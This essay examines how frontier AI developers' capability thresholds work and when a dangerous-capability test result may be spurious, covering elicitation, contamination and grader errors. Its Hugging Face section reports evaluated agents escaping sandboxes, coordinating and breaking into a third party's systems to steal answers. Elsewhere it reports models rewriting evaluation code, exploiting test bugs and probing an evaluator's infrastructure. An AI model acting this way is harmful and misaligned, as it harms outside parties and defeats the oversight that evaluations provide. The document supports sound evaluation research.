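# False alarms in frontier AI safety: what to do when a dangerous-capability result may be an error

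## Capability thresholds and what follows when a test reaches one

A frontier AI safety policy sets out in advance how a company that builds highly capable AI models will handle the severe risks those models may bring. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). All three companies build their policies around capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the company calls for stronger safeguards and, in some cases, a pause. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon.

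Companies learn whether a model is near a capability threshold mostly by testing it, and test results can be misleading. A capability alarm is a test result or other evidence suggesting that a model has reached or come close to a threshold. The alarm is spurious if the model does not have the dangerous ability. For instance, the model may have seen the answers in training, or the testers may have graded it wrongly. Dismissing a real alarm can do far more harm than acting on a spurious one, which wastes time and money and keeps a good model out of use. When the result first comes in, it may be impossible to tell whether the alarm is real.

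### How testers measure a dangerous ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Many of these tests are harmless in themselves. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, testers set up a practice computer with no connection to the outside world, leave a flaw in its software, and hide a short string of characters in a file that only someone who exploits the flaw can open. They give the model access to the machine, and it passes if it returns the correct string. Testers might run forty such exercises of rising difficulty and report how many the model solves. The company wants to know whether the model could break into real systems with real defenders, which these exercises measure only indirectly.

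The score also depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and extra training, to bring out the best a model can do. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may turn down all forty exercises and score zero, even if it has the skill to solve them. Much of the effort goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model will usually solve far more exercises with a command line, a file for notes and ten tries at each than it could by writing text in a chat window.

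OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the standard for elicitation at what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Testers are to use the strongest settings, a variant of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because better scaffolds keep appearing after the test. Strong elicitation makes a false negative, in which the test misses a real danger, less likely. But it also adds components to the test, and any of them can produce an artefact, meaning a feature of the result that comes from how testers made or ran the test.

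A safeguard keeps a dangerous ability from doing harm, usually without removing the ability itself. A company can train the model to refuse certain requests, run filters that block dangerous answers, watch for misuse, or limit access to users it has vetted. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can remove its trained refusals. Different stages call for different measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, pairs research with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal use with alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release with protection against misuse at scale.

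### From a score to a decision

Suppose the new model solves 28 of the forty exercises. That score means little without a threshold to compare it with. The first threshold a model reaches is the alert threshold, a test score that companies set below the capability threshold to give warning in time. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment, and they can draw on expert judgement as well as scores. Models improve between assessments, so an alarm that went off only at the dangerous level would come too late. Because of this buffer, some alerts will go off while the model is still well short of danger.

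OpenAI's equivalent is the "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff put the scores, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which gathers slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or tests by outside organisations. If no score reached its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold. The group considers the soundness of the tests as well as the scores, so it should catch a false alarm at this step. It sends its finding as a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final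 decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

A pause is only one possible outcome of this process. If Google's staff conclude that the model is still far from the dangerous level and that the risk remains acceptable, their response plan may amount to resetting the alert threshold. This is the closest the three policies come to a written procedure for a premature alarm. OpenAI asks its advisory group for steps that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when the company could not rule out in August 2026 that Astra had reached the top level for hacking, it paused only the internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling the model out by early September.

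### Where each company draws its thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similar concerns about biological and chemical weapons but word them differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its first threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, with serious potential for catastrophe. Its second threshold, for new kinds of weapon, is a model that could replace the scarce expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need from one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI also distinguishes between helping novices create known threats and helping experts create new ones. Google has a level for models that give actors with low to medium resources enough "uplift" to add expected harm on a severe scale, and a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe.

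The lists differ on other risks. OpenAI and Google each have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table has none. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems embedded so deeply in important institutions that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. Google has a related level for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control, and an exploratory one for large-scale manipulation. All three companies do have a threshold for models that speed up or take over AI research.

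Almost none of these definitions contain a quantity that a test could measure. "Significantly help" and "severe scale" describe effects in the world, so someone has to argue from a score, such as 28 out of 40, to a conclusion about those effects. OpenAI does give a number for AI self-improvement, where the top level includes a model that brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But a company would observe that in its own research record after the fact, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator.

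### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of its three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit flaws unknown to the defenders in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

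In practice, High and Critical differ in when safeguards must be ready. At High, OpenAI can continue training with security controls around the model, but it must have adequate safeguards before release. For hacking ability, it also wants safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use. At Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, because a thief, a malicious employee or the model itself could do harm with such abilities long before any customer has access.

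For every Critical threshold, OpenAI adds an instruction to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the plainest pause trigger in any of the three policies, but it is narrower than it looks because OpenAI itself writes the specification that ends the halt. In April 2025 the company had specified only the High standard and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that the rewriting came after Astra had neared the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold, describes a delay to parts of its development and release while staff strengthened and tested protections.

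OpenAI has since proposed moving the checks earlier still. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), a post by the company, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, developers could not continue a run without an argument that it is safe, even if no test had raised an alarm. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

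### Who decides, and what must follow

| Policy | What raises the alarm | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No fixed score. Staff weigh tests and other evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for markedly stronger models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A published risk analysis and the company's own planned safeguards. Promised delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
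| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A score above an indicative threshold, read with other evidence | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The board can reverse the decision | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | An alert threshold, drawn from scores, expert assessment or other sources | The "appropriate governance function", which Google does not name | A response plan. Before public release, a safety case and a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable |

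A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Google requires one before it publicly releases a model at its critical levels. If such a model speeds up AI research, Google also requires one before high-risk internal use. Further training doesn't require a safety case, but the weights must still be protected. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges that security adequate.

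In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its prespecified evaluations with a requirement to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious about real ones. The change lets staff discount a faulty result, but it also leaves outsiders without a score they can cite to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Each company may also consider what its rivals are doing. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk, and stay more protective than that developer. Google may take into account what other public models can already do. At Anthropic, a decision to go ahead that relies heavily on such comparisons needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term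 Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints part of the board.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic's first policy made a stronger promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise lasted through version 2.2. Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) replaced it with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

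The main argument in the new policy is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added in its announcement that governments had moved slowly, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards envisaged for later levels. The research organisation RAND calls its own highest standard of model security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

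Its remaining reason bears directly on false alarms. Anthropic found a "zone of ambiguity" where it had expected thresholds to be clear moments that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic had put safeguards in place despite the uncertainty, but a company that is unsure whether its own alarm is real has a weak case for asking competitors to stop.

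These reasons carry different weight, because the problems with the tests had already happened, while a race in which one developer pausing alone would make the world less safe was a forecast. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection matches theirs. Both promises apply only to models past the threshold for automated AI research. Even a well-confirmed alarm about biological weapons would not trigger a promised delay, although Anthropic writes that it would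 "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. That objection holds even if Anthropic is right about its competitors, since people who had trusted the promises could not undo those decisions. He also thought the new policy's exact wording deserved less attention than usual, because its basic design principle is flexibility. Anthropic has replaced hard rules with public goals and grades its own progress on them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one of these goals, a method for finding holes in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, as complete in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals may well speed up safety work, but missing one does not require the company to stop anything.

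Anthropic has since held back a model anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay would last six weeks, to give researchers time to develop new protections. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates whom the company had once counted as its closest allies. Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

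## What makes a capability alarm spurious

A company that raises an alarm because a model solved 28 of 40 hacking exercises is making a claim that goes well beyond the score. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that people often present benchmark results as direct measurements when they are inferences. Reading a score as evidence of ability relies on some theory of what it means to be able to do the task.

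*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". It separates competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. Testers see only performance, but a capability alarm is about competence. An alarm is therefore spurious if the model would not reliably succeed at the dangerous task, at the level the threshold describes, even if it tried. This depends on the model's ability and is a separate question from whether the test was good, though the two are easy to confuse.

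### Four steps from a score to a danger

Examiners in other fields have long faced the same gap. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe a framework that the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed, and apply it to medical training. An examiner scores a trainee on a simulator, combines several scores into an overall result, assumes that the trainee would do as well with a real patient, and decides whether to let the trainee practise. Any of these inferences can fail. An alarm about an AI model depends on a similar chain:

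1. The recorded score matches what the model did.
2. The score reflects the ability the testers set out to measure.
3. That ability carries over from the test to the real threat.
4. The ability is at or above the capability threshold.

Suppose the grading script accepts a blank answer in ten of the forty exercises. The model has solved 18, but the testers report 28, so the reported score is wrong. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats such mistakes separately because the argument has failed before anyone extends it beyond the test. Scoring errors can overstate or understate a model's capability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which models rewrote the evaluation code to report success, as well as a scoring bug that led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by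 16%.

A test score can be accurate but have a cause other than the ability being tested. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer but often reads high in men who don't have it. With AI models, the cause is often that the model got its answers in a way that doesn't require the ability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical task in which the model receives flawed code and must exploit the flaw to obtain a secret. If the training data included the task, the model may write the solution from memory. If the model can search the web, testers learn whether it can use flaws that other people have found, but not whether it can find new ones. Removing web access makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have it.

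A capability estimate can change greatly depending on how evaluators score cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden shortcuts. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

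Even if the model solved the exercises honestly, its ability may exist only inside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that standard benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in real-world settings. Gekker and colleagues note that a model may write malicious code that most basic security tools would catch, and that such code would probably do no damage in a monitored network. Reynolds describes a less obvious failure, in which two studies are each sound but leave a step between them untested. One study might show that a model solves hacking exercises with no defenders present, and another that intruders who get past a company's outer defences usually reach its data. Both are about "hacking", but neither study shows the model getting past a company's defences.

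Finally, the ability may be real and useful to attackers but still below the threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE, so an alarm at the Critical level would have overstated a real danger. Gekker and colleagues want developers to define thresholds at the design stage, clearly enough that experts who see the results can agree on whether a model has crossed one. If a threshold is worded as loosely as "significantly help", two experts could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether the alarm was spurious.

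### Early alarms, precautions and lucky hits

An alarm can be premature without being spurious. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing within a margin of the dangerous level as well as at it, so that testers can follow a model's progress. Companies set alert thresholds for much the same reason. An alert that goes off when a model is close to the dangerous level is accurate, and only one that goes off when the model is nowhere near that level is spurious. Staff can still misreport an accurate early warning by saying that the model has already reached the dangerous level.

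A precautionary classification reflects the limits of a developer's evidence, so it isn't a false positive merely because the model later proves to be safe. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company could not rule out such capabilities in Astra. That statement could have been correct even if later tests had put Astra well below the critical level. It is still fair to criticise a precautionary classification if an easy test would have settled the question.

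An alarm can also be correct even though the test that raised it was flawed. A smoke detector with a wiring fault might happen to go off during a real fire, and finding the fault would not make the house safe. Similarly, a model might score highly because it had seen the answers, although it could have solved the tasks without them. Staff who discovered this and stood down would be correct that the test was flawed but would miss a real capability.

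Reynolds quotes Kane's remark that a chain of reasoning "is only as strong as its weakest link". A weak link limits how much the score can support, but it doesn't make the conclusion false. METR respected this difference with GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped relying on its own figures and used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

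### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built the test, *ExploitGym*, from 898 real software flaws. Testers give the model a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw. The model must turn these into a working attack that retrieves a secret string, called a flag. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier route. In May 2026, the best two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on 157 and 120 tasks, respectively.

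OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, with reduced safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how copies of these models, working as agents on separate tasks, escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet, left messages for one another and began looking for solutions. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer assets the agents accessed were five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

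The results were worthless as a measure of whether the agents could solve the tasks. Most of the agents already had the right flags, which they could work out from the benchmark's public code. They carried on because they had read that a judge would check their method. OpenAI's own version of the grader had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face brought the agents "no improvement on evaluation score". The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these. A sudden run of correct flags on those tasks would have looked like a breakthrough in writing exploits, even though the agents had cheated.

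Yet the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, regardless of the score. The record is unusually good because Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The software developer Simon Willison used this point against readers who called the story a marketing stunt, replying that they would now have to include Hugging Face in the conspiracy (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

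There is also little doubt about which ability the agents used. They found previously unknown flaws and combined them with login details that other people had left exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. These were real systems, so there is little reason for the usual worry about whether a skill carries over to the real world. OpenAI (2026) drew the same conclusion on 21 July, writing that the incident implied that "theoretical capabilities" seen in tests apply in real-world settings.

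An ExploitGym score earned without cheating could not have shown as much as the break-in did. ExploitGym's testers give the model the flaw, whereas OpenAI's Critical level includes both finding and exploiting flaws. The best scores in May also came with standard defences switched off. Reynolds notes that a study of real use may bypass a benchmark instead of extending it, and the break-in did this by accident.

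The level of the ability is harder to judge. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the agents had reached some accounts on other services because "the front door was left open". Willison relates that Hugging Face's team thought a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and that the difference was speed. OpenAI believes the agents did far more by pooling their work than any one of them could have done alone. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to many well-protected critical systems, while the agents had broken into only a few.

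OpenAI's technical report, on the other hand, describes the targets as "hardened production environments". A determined attacker could also run a group of agents, so the pooling is a weak objection. The stronger doubts are about whether the ability was High or Critical, not whether the models could hack.

OpenAI did not base its alarm about Astra on the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the two as separate developments, and Astra was not involved in the break-in. Fortune reported that Astra was the first model meeting the Critical threshold that OpenAI planned to release. We can't tell from that wording whether the internal research model also met the threshold.

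An alarm can be real even when the score that raised it is spurious. Discarding the ExploitGym results would have been right, but it would not have justified standing down. A low score can also mislead. Kirgis and colleagues observe that an agent can demonstrate dangerous capabilities and still fail its task, so a low score may hide the capability the testers are looking for.

Failed attacks are much weaker evidence of ability than successful ones. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a failed attack. A setup error had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. It set off a security alert and obtained nothing. AISI learned something about what the model would try, but much less about what it could do. The opposite mistake is to read good behaviour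 as a lack of skill. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If someone removed those instructions and software, the models would presumably be as skilled as before.

### The same answers, obtained in three ways

Suppose a model returns correct answers to 300 ExploitGym tasks, nearly twice the best result of May 2026, and staff raise an alarm about its ability to write exploits. They then discover that it had access to the answers. That access invalidates the score, but it doesn't necessarily make the alarm spurious.

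If the answers were in the training data, the score reflects memory and doesn't support an alarm about writing new exploits. A memorised list of flags is useless to an attacker, but the model could use a memorised, complete working attack against any computer whose owner had never fixed the old flaw. In that case, a more modest alarm about helping unskilled attackers use old exploits might still be justified.

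An alarm about hacking is spurious if a tester left the answers in the test folder by mistake, because the model only had to open a file to find them. If the instructions forbade looking, the developers may have reason to worry about the model's honesty, but opening the file still isn't evidence of hacking skill. It would be evidence if the folder had been locked and the model had bypassed the lock.

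In both cases the model may still have the dangerous ability. The company knows only what it knew before the test, so it has reason to test again rather than assume the model is safe.

If the model stole the answers from a third party, the alarm still stands, but the evidence for it is now the theft. The strength of that evidence depends on the defenses the model got past. Guessing an unchanged factory password would be poor evidence, whereas combining several previously unknown flaws in a live system would be very good evidence. Staff would also have to rewrite the alarm around the break-in, since they could no longer claim that the model had solved 300 tasks.

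Whether an alarm is spurious depends on the abilities the model needed to get the answers the way it did, and how close those abilities come to the danger the threshold describes. Sometimes the alarm belongs to a different threshold. If a model stole the answers to a biology test by hacking, the alarm about biological weapons would be spurious, but staff would have a new one about hacking.

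## Contamination: when the model has seen the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, or close copies of them. It usually happens by accident. Developers train models on enormous collections of text and code, much of it from the public internet, where people who build tests often publish them for others to use.

### How test material gets into training data

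The most direct source of contamination is a copy of the test itself, which developers collect from a public code repository along with other training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions, which can preserve the structure of a problem without its wording. Hacking exercises are especially exposed because players often post step-by-step write-ups after a contest. Similarly, *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found models repeating accepted answers from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow almost word for word.

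Synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model, is a newer route for contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that developers now often use models to reword text on a large scale. If that text includes a test question, the model can produce many versions of the question that share almost none of its wording.

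Exact copies of test questions sometimes get past the filters meant to remove them. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, word for word in the training data of the model Olmo 3. Olmo's developers had filtered the data for duplicates and were reporting ZebraLogic scores, though they have since fixed the error. The researchers could find the copies only because Olmo's training data is public, and they warn against assuming that Olmo is worse than models whose data is secret.

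### How it raises the score

Gekker and colleagues report a case in which a model answered from memory. The model was asked to extract a secret string from a file. It never accessed the file, but it wrote out a command and the command's supposed output, which included the correct string.

Contamination can also help a model less directly, through exposure to many similar problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three maths problems of a certain kind with one that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern.

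Spiesberger and colleagues measured this effect by training three small models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. For each question, they added four rewordings per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of how often such duplicates occur naturally. The models then scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than cleanly trained ones on the other half of the test, which they had never seen in any form. On a related test, two of the three showed little or no gain. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles also barely helped. Still, the MuSR result means testers can't be sure a result is clean just because they wrote new questions to the old template.

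### What each detection method misses

Developers usually look for contamination with a text-overlap search, which removes training documents that share a long enough run of words or characters with the test. This catches copies but misses paraphrases. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filters on reworded duplicates that they had already confirmed, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Outsiders can rarely run such a search, because they don't have the training data.

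Test builders can make the search easier by placing a unique random string, called a marker, in every test file. Developers can then leave any document containing it out of the training data. If a model can recite the marker, it has almost certainly trained on the files. The marker doesn't help with questions that people have pasted into forums without it, or with write-ups of the solutions, which never contained it.

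A third method is to alter the test and see whether the score drops. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) suggests randomising the usernames, passwords and file paths in hacking exercises for each run. This stops a model from reusing a memorised password, but a model that remembers which flaw to exploit can still exploit it. Gekker and colleagues propose that an altered exercise is different enough if connecting it to the original is harder than solving it from scratch, though they admit that this is difficult to establish. Heavier changes may also make the exercise harder or easier, and the score could then change for reasons other than memory.

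No existing detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training, according to a systematic review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). A clean result from one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a score is sound.

### Comparing older and newer exercises

Testers can also compare a model's results on material from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Suppose the model solves 28 of the 40 hacking exercises, all of which were online before the cutoff, and 16 of another 40 that appeared afterwards. If the two sets are equally hard, memory accounts for about 12 of the 28 solutions. With an alert threshold of 20, staff might conclude that contamination caused the alarm.

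But the newer exercises may be harder. To check, the testers run an earlier model whose training ended before either set appeared, so it can't have memorised any of the exercises.

| Invented results | Older exercises solved, of 40 | Newer exercises solved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 28 | 16 |
| Earlier model, trained before either set appeared | 18 | 10 |

The earlier model also solves eight fewer exercises on the newer set than on the original. Greater difficulty would then explain eight of the twelve exercises by which the new model's score dropped, and memorization only four. Without contamination, the new model would have solved about 24 of the original forty, which is still above the alert threshold, so the alarm is still warranted.

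This correction is rough. It assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of exercises, and with only forty exercises in each set, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four.

*CyberGym* (2025) made a comparison of this kind, but without the earlier model as a control. It asks models to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws and compares their results on flaws made public before and after each model's cutoff. Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7% on the older flaws to 5.6% on the newer ones. The drop was not statistically significant, but GPT-4.1 solved only eight of the 142 newer flaws, so the test could easily have missed a real drop of that size. The results are evidence against a large contamination effect in CyberGym, but not against a moderate one.

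*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* points out that attackers sometimes use a flaw before its official publication, so details may be in the training data even if the flaw was published after the training cutoff. Testing only on recent flaws also leaves out older techniques, which still matter because many corporate networks run old software.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

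SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% (about 82 problems). In 35.5% (49 problems), the hidden tests required particular details of the code and so rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8% (26 problems), the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. These shares would probably be lower across all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit ones that o3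 had struggled with.

The faulty tests helped expose the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model trained on the release notes could pass tests that a good programmer working only from the description would probably have failed.

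OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over up to 15 turns, and used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three could recite the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID.

This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much that raised their scores. The 31 suspicious solutions amount to about 6% of the benchmark. The faulty tests also lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions, so the best score of 80.9% combined two errors in opposite directions. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

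### How much contamination adds to hacking scores

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered three models in five live hacking contests, where the exercises were new and had no published solutions. The models solved an average of 6.3% of them, compared with 14.4% on a public benchmark of exercises from 2017 to 2023. Contest ratings suggested that the two sets were about equally hard, but Lee and colleagues call those ratings coarse and say they can't cleanly separate the effects of difficulty and contamination.

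Their second experiment avoids that problem by using the same exercises twice. They told two of the models to ignore anything they already knew about an exercise and rely on their own reasoning. The share solved fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, a relative drop of 29%. This is probably the better of the two estimates, though a model may be unable to follow the instruction. The instruction might also discourage a model from using legitimate general security knowledge.

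The three models ranked in the same order on the live contests as on the public benchmark. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but much less so for a company with a capability threshold, which has to know how capable a model is, not just whether it beats another.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found far less contamination in the step-by-step records of six newer models. Of 1,056 correct flags, only 17 came from memory or from looking up the answer, while 151 came from exercises that had left the flag exposed. In one of those 17 cases, a model failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, described the exercise as "well-known" and produced the flag anyway.

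The two studies are compatible because they count different things. Milner and colleagues count a solution as genuine if the model carried out an attack before the flag appeared. A model that remembered the published solution and performed it step by step would pass that check. The instruction in *CTFusion* was meant to discourage this use of memory.

### When memorised knowledge still counts

Whether contamination undermines an alarm depends on what the threshold is about. Some thresholds, including Anthropic's first for biological weapons and OpenAI's High level in biology, concern giving dangerous knowledge to a novice. A correct, usable explanation helps a novice whether the model worked it out or memorized it. If the model can solve a laboratory problem because its training data included a test question with a full explanation, it can pass that explanation on. The result still shows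 that the model can provide this knowledge, but testers can no longer assume it would do as well on topics outside the test.

A memorised answer may still be useless outside the test. A model could have learned that the answer to question 17 is C without being able to explain why, or to recognise the same problem when a user describes it in other words. This objection applies particularly to multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes WMDP-Bio, a widely used public test of biology knowledge, as a proxy that does not directly measure dangerous capabilities. The researchers also made a stricter version by removing questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

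Testers can meet the objection by asking for the same knowledge in an open-ended question, then asking for something that follows from it. *CGBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in clinical genetics, tried a related check by replacing the scientific papers that a model was supposed to read with their identification numbers. The model did worse on the most detailed classifications but still better than chance, possibly because it already knew about the genetic variants from its training. That prior knowledge is a problem for a test of reading comprehension, but it is part of what testers want to measure when a threshold concerns what a model can tell a novice.

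Material that reached the training data through the public internet was also available to the novice. Gekker and colleagues distinguish a system's absolute risk from its marginal risk, which is what it adds to the information and tools that people already have. Reciting a page that anyone could find adds little, but finding the right page, explaining it and adapting it to a beginner's mistakes could add a lot. A contaminated score can't show whether the model does more than recite, so I would treat the alarm as unresolved until open-ended questions had settled that.

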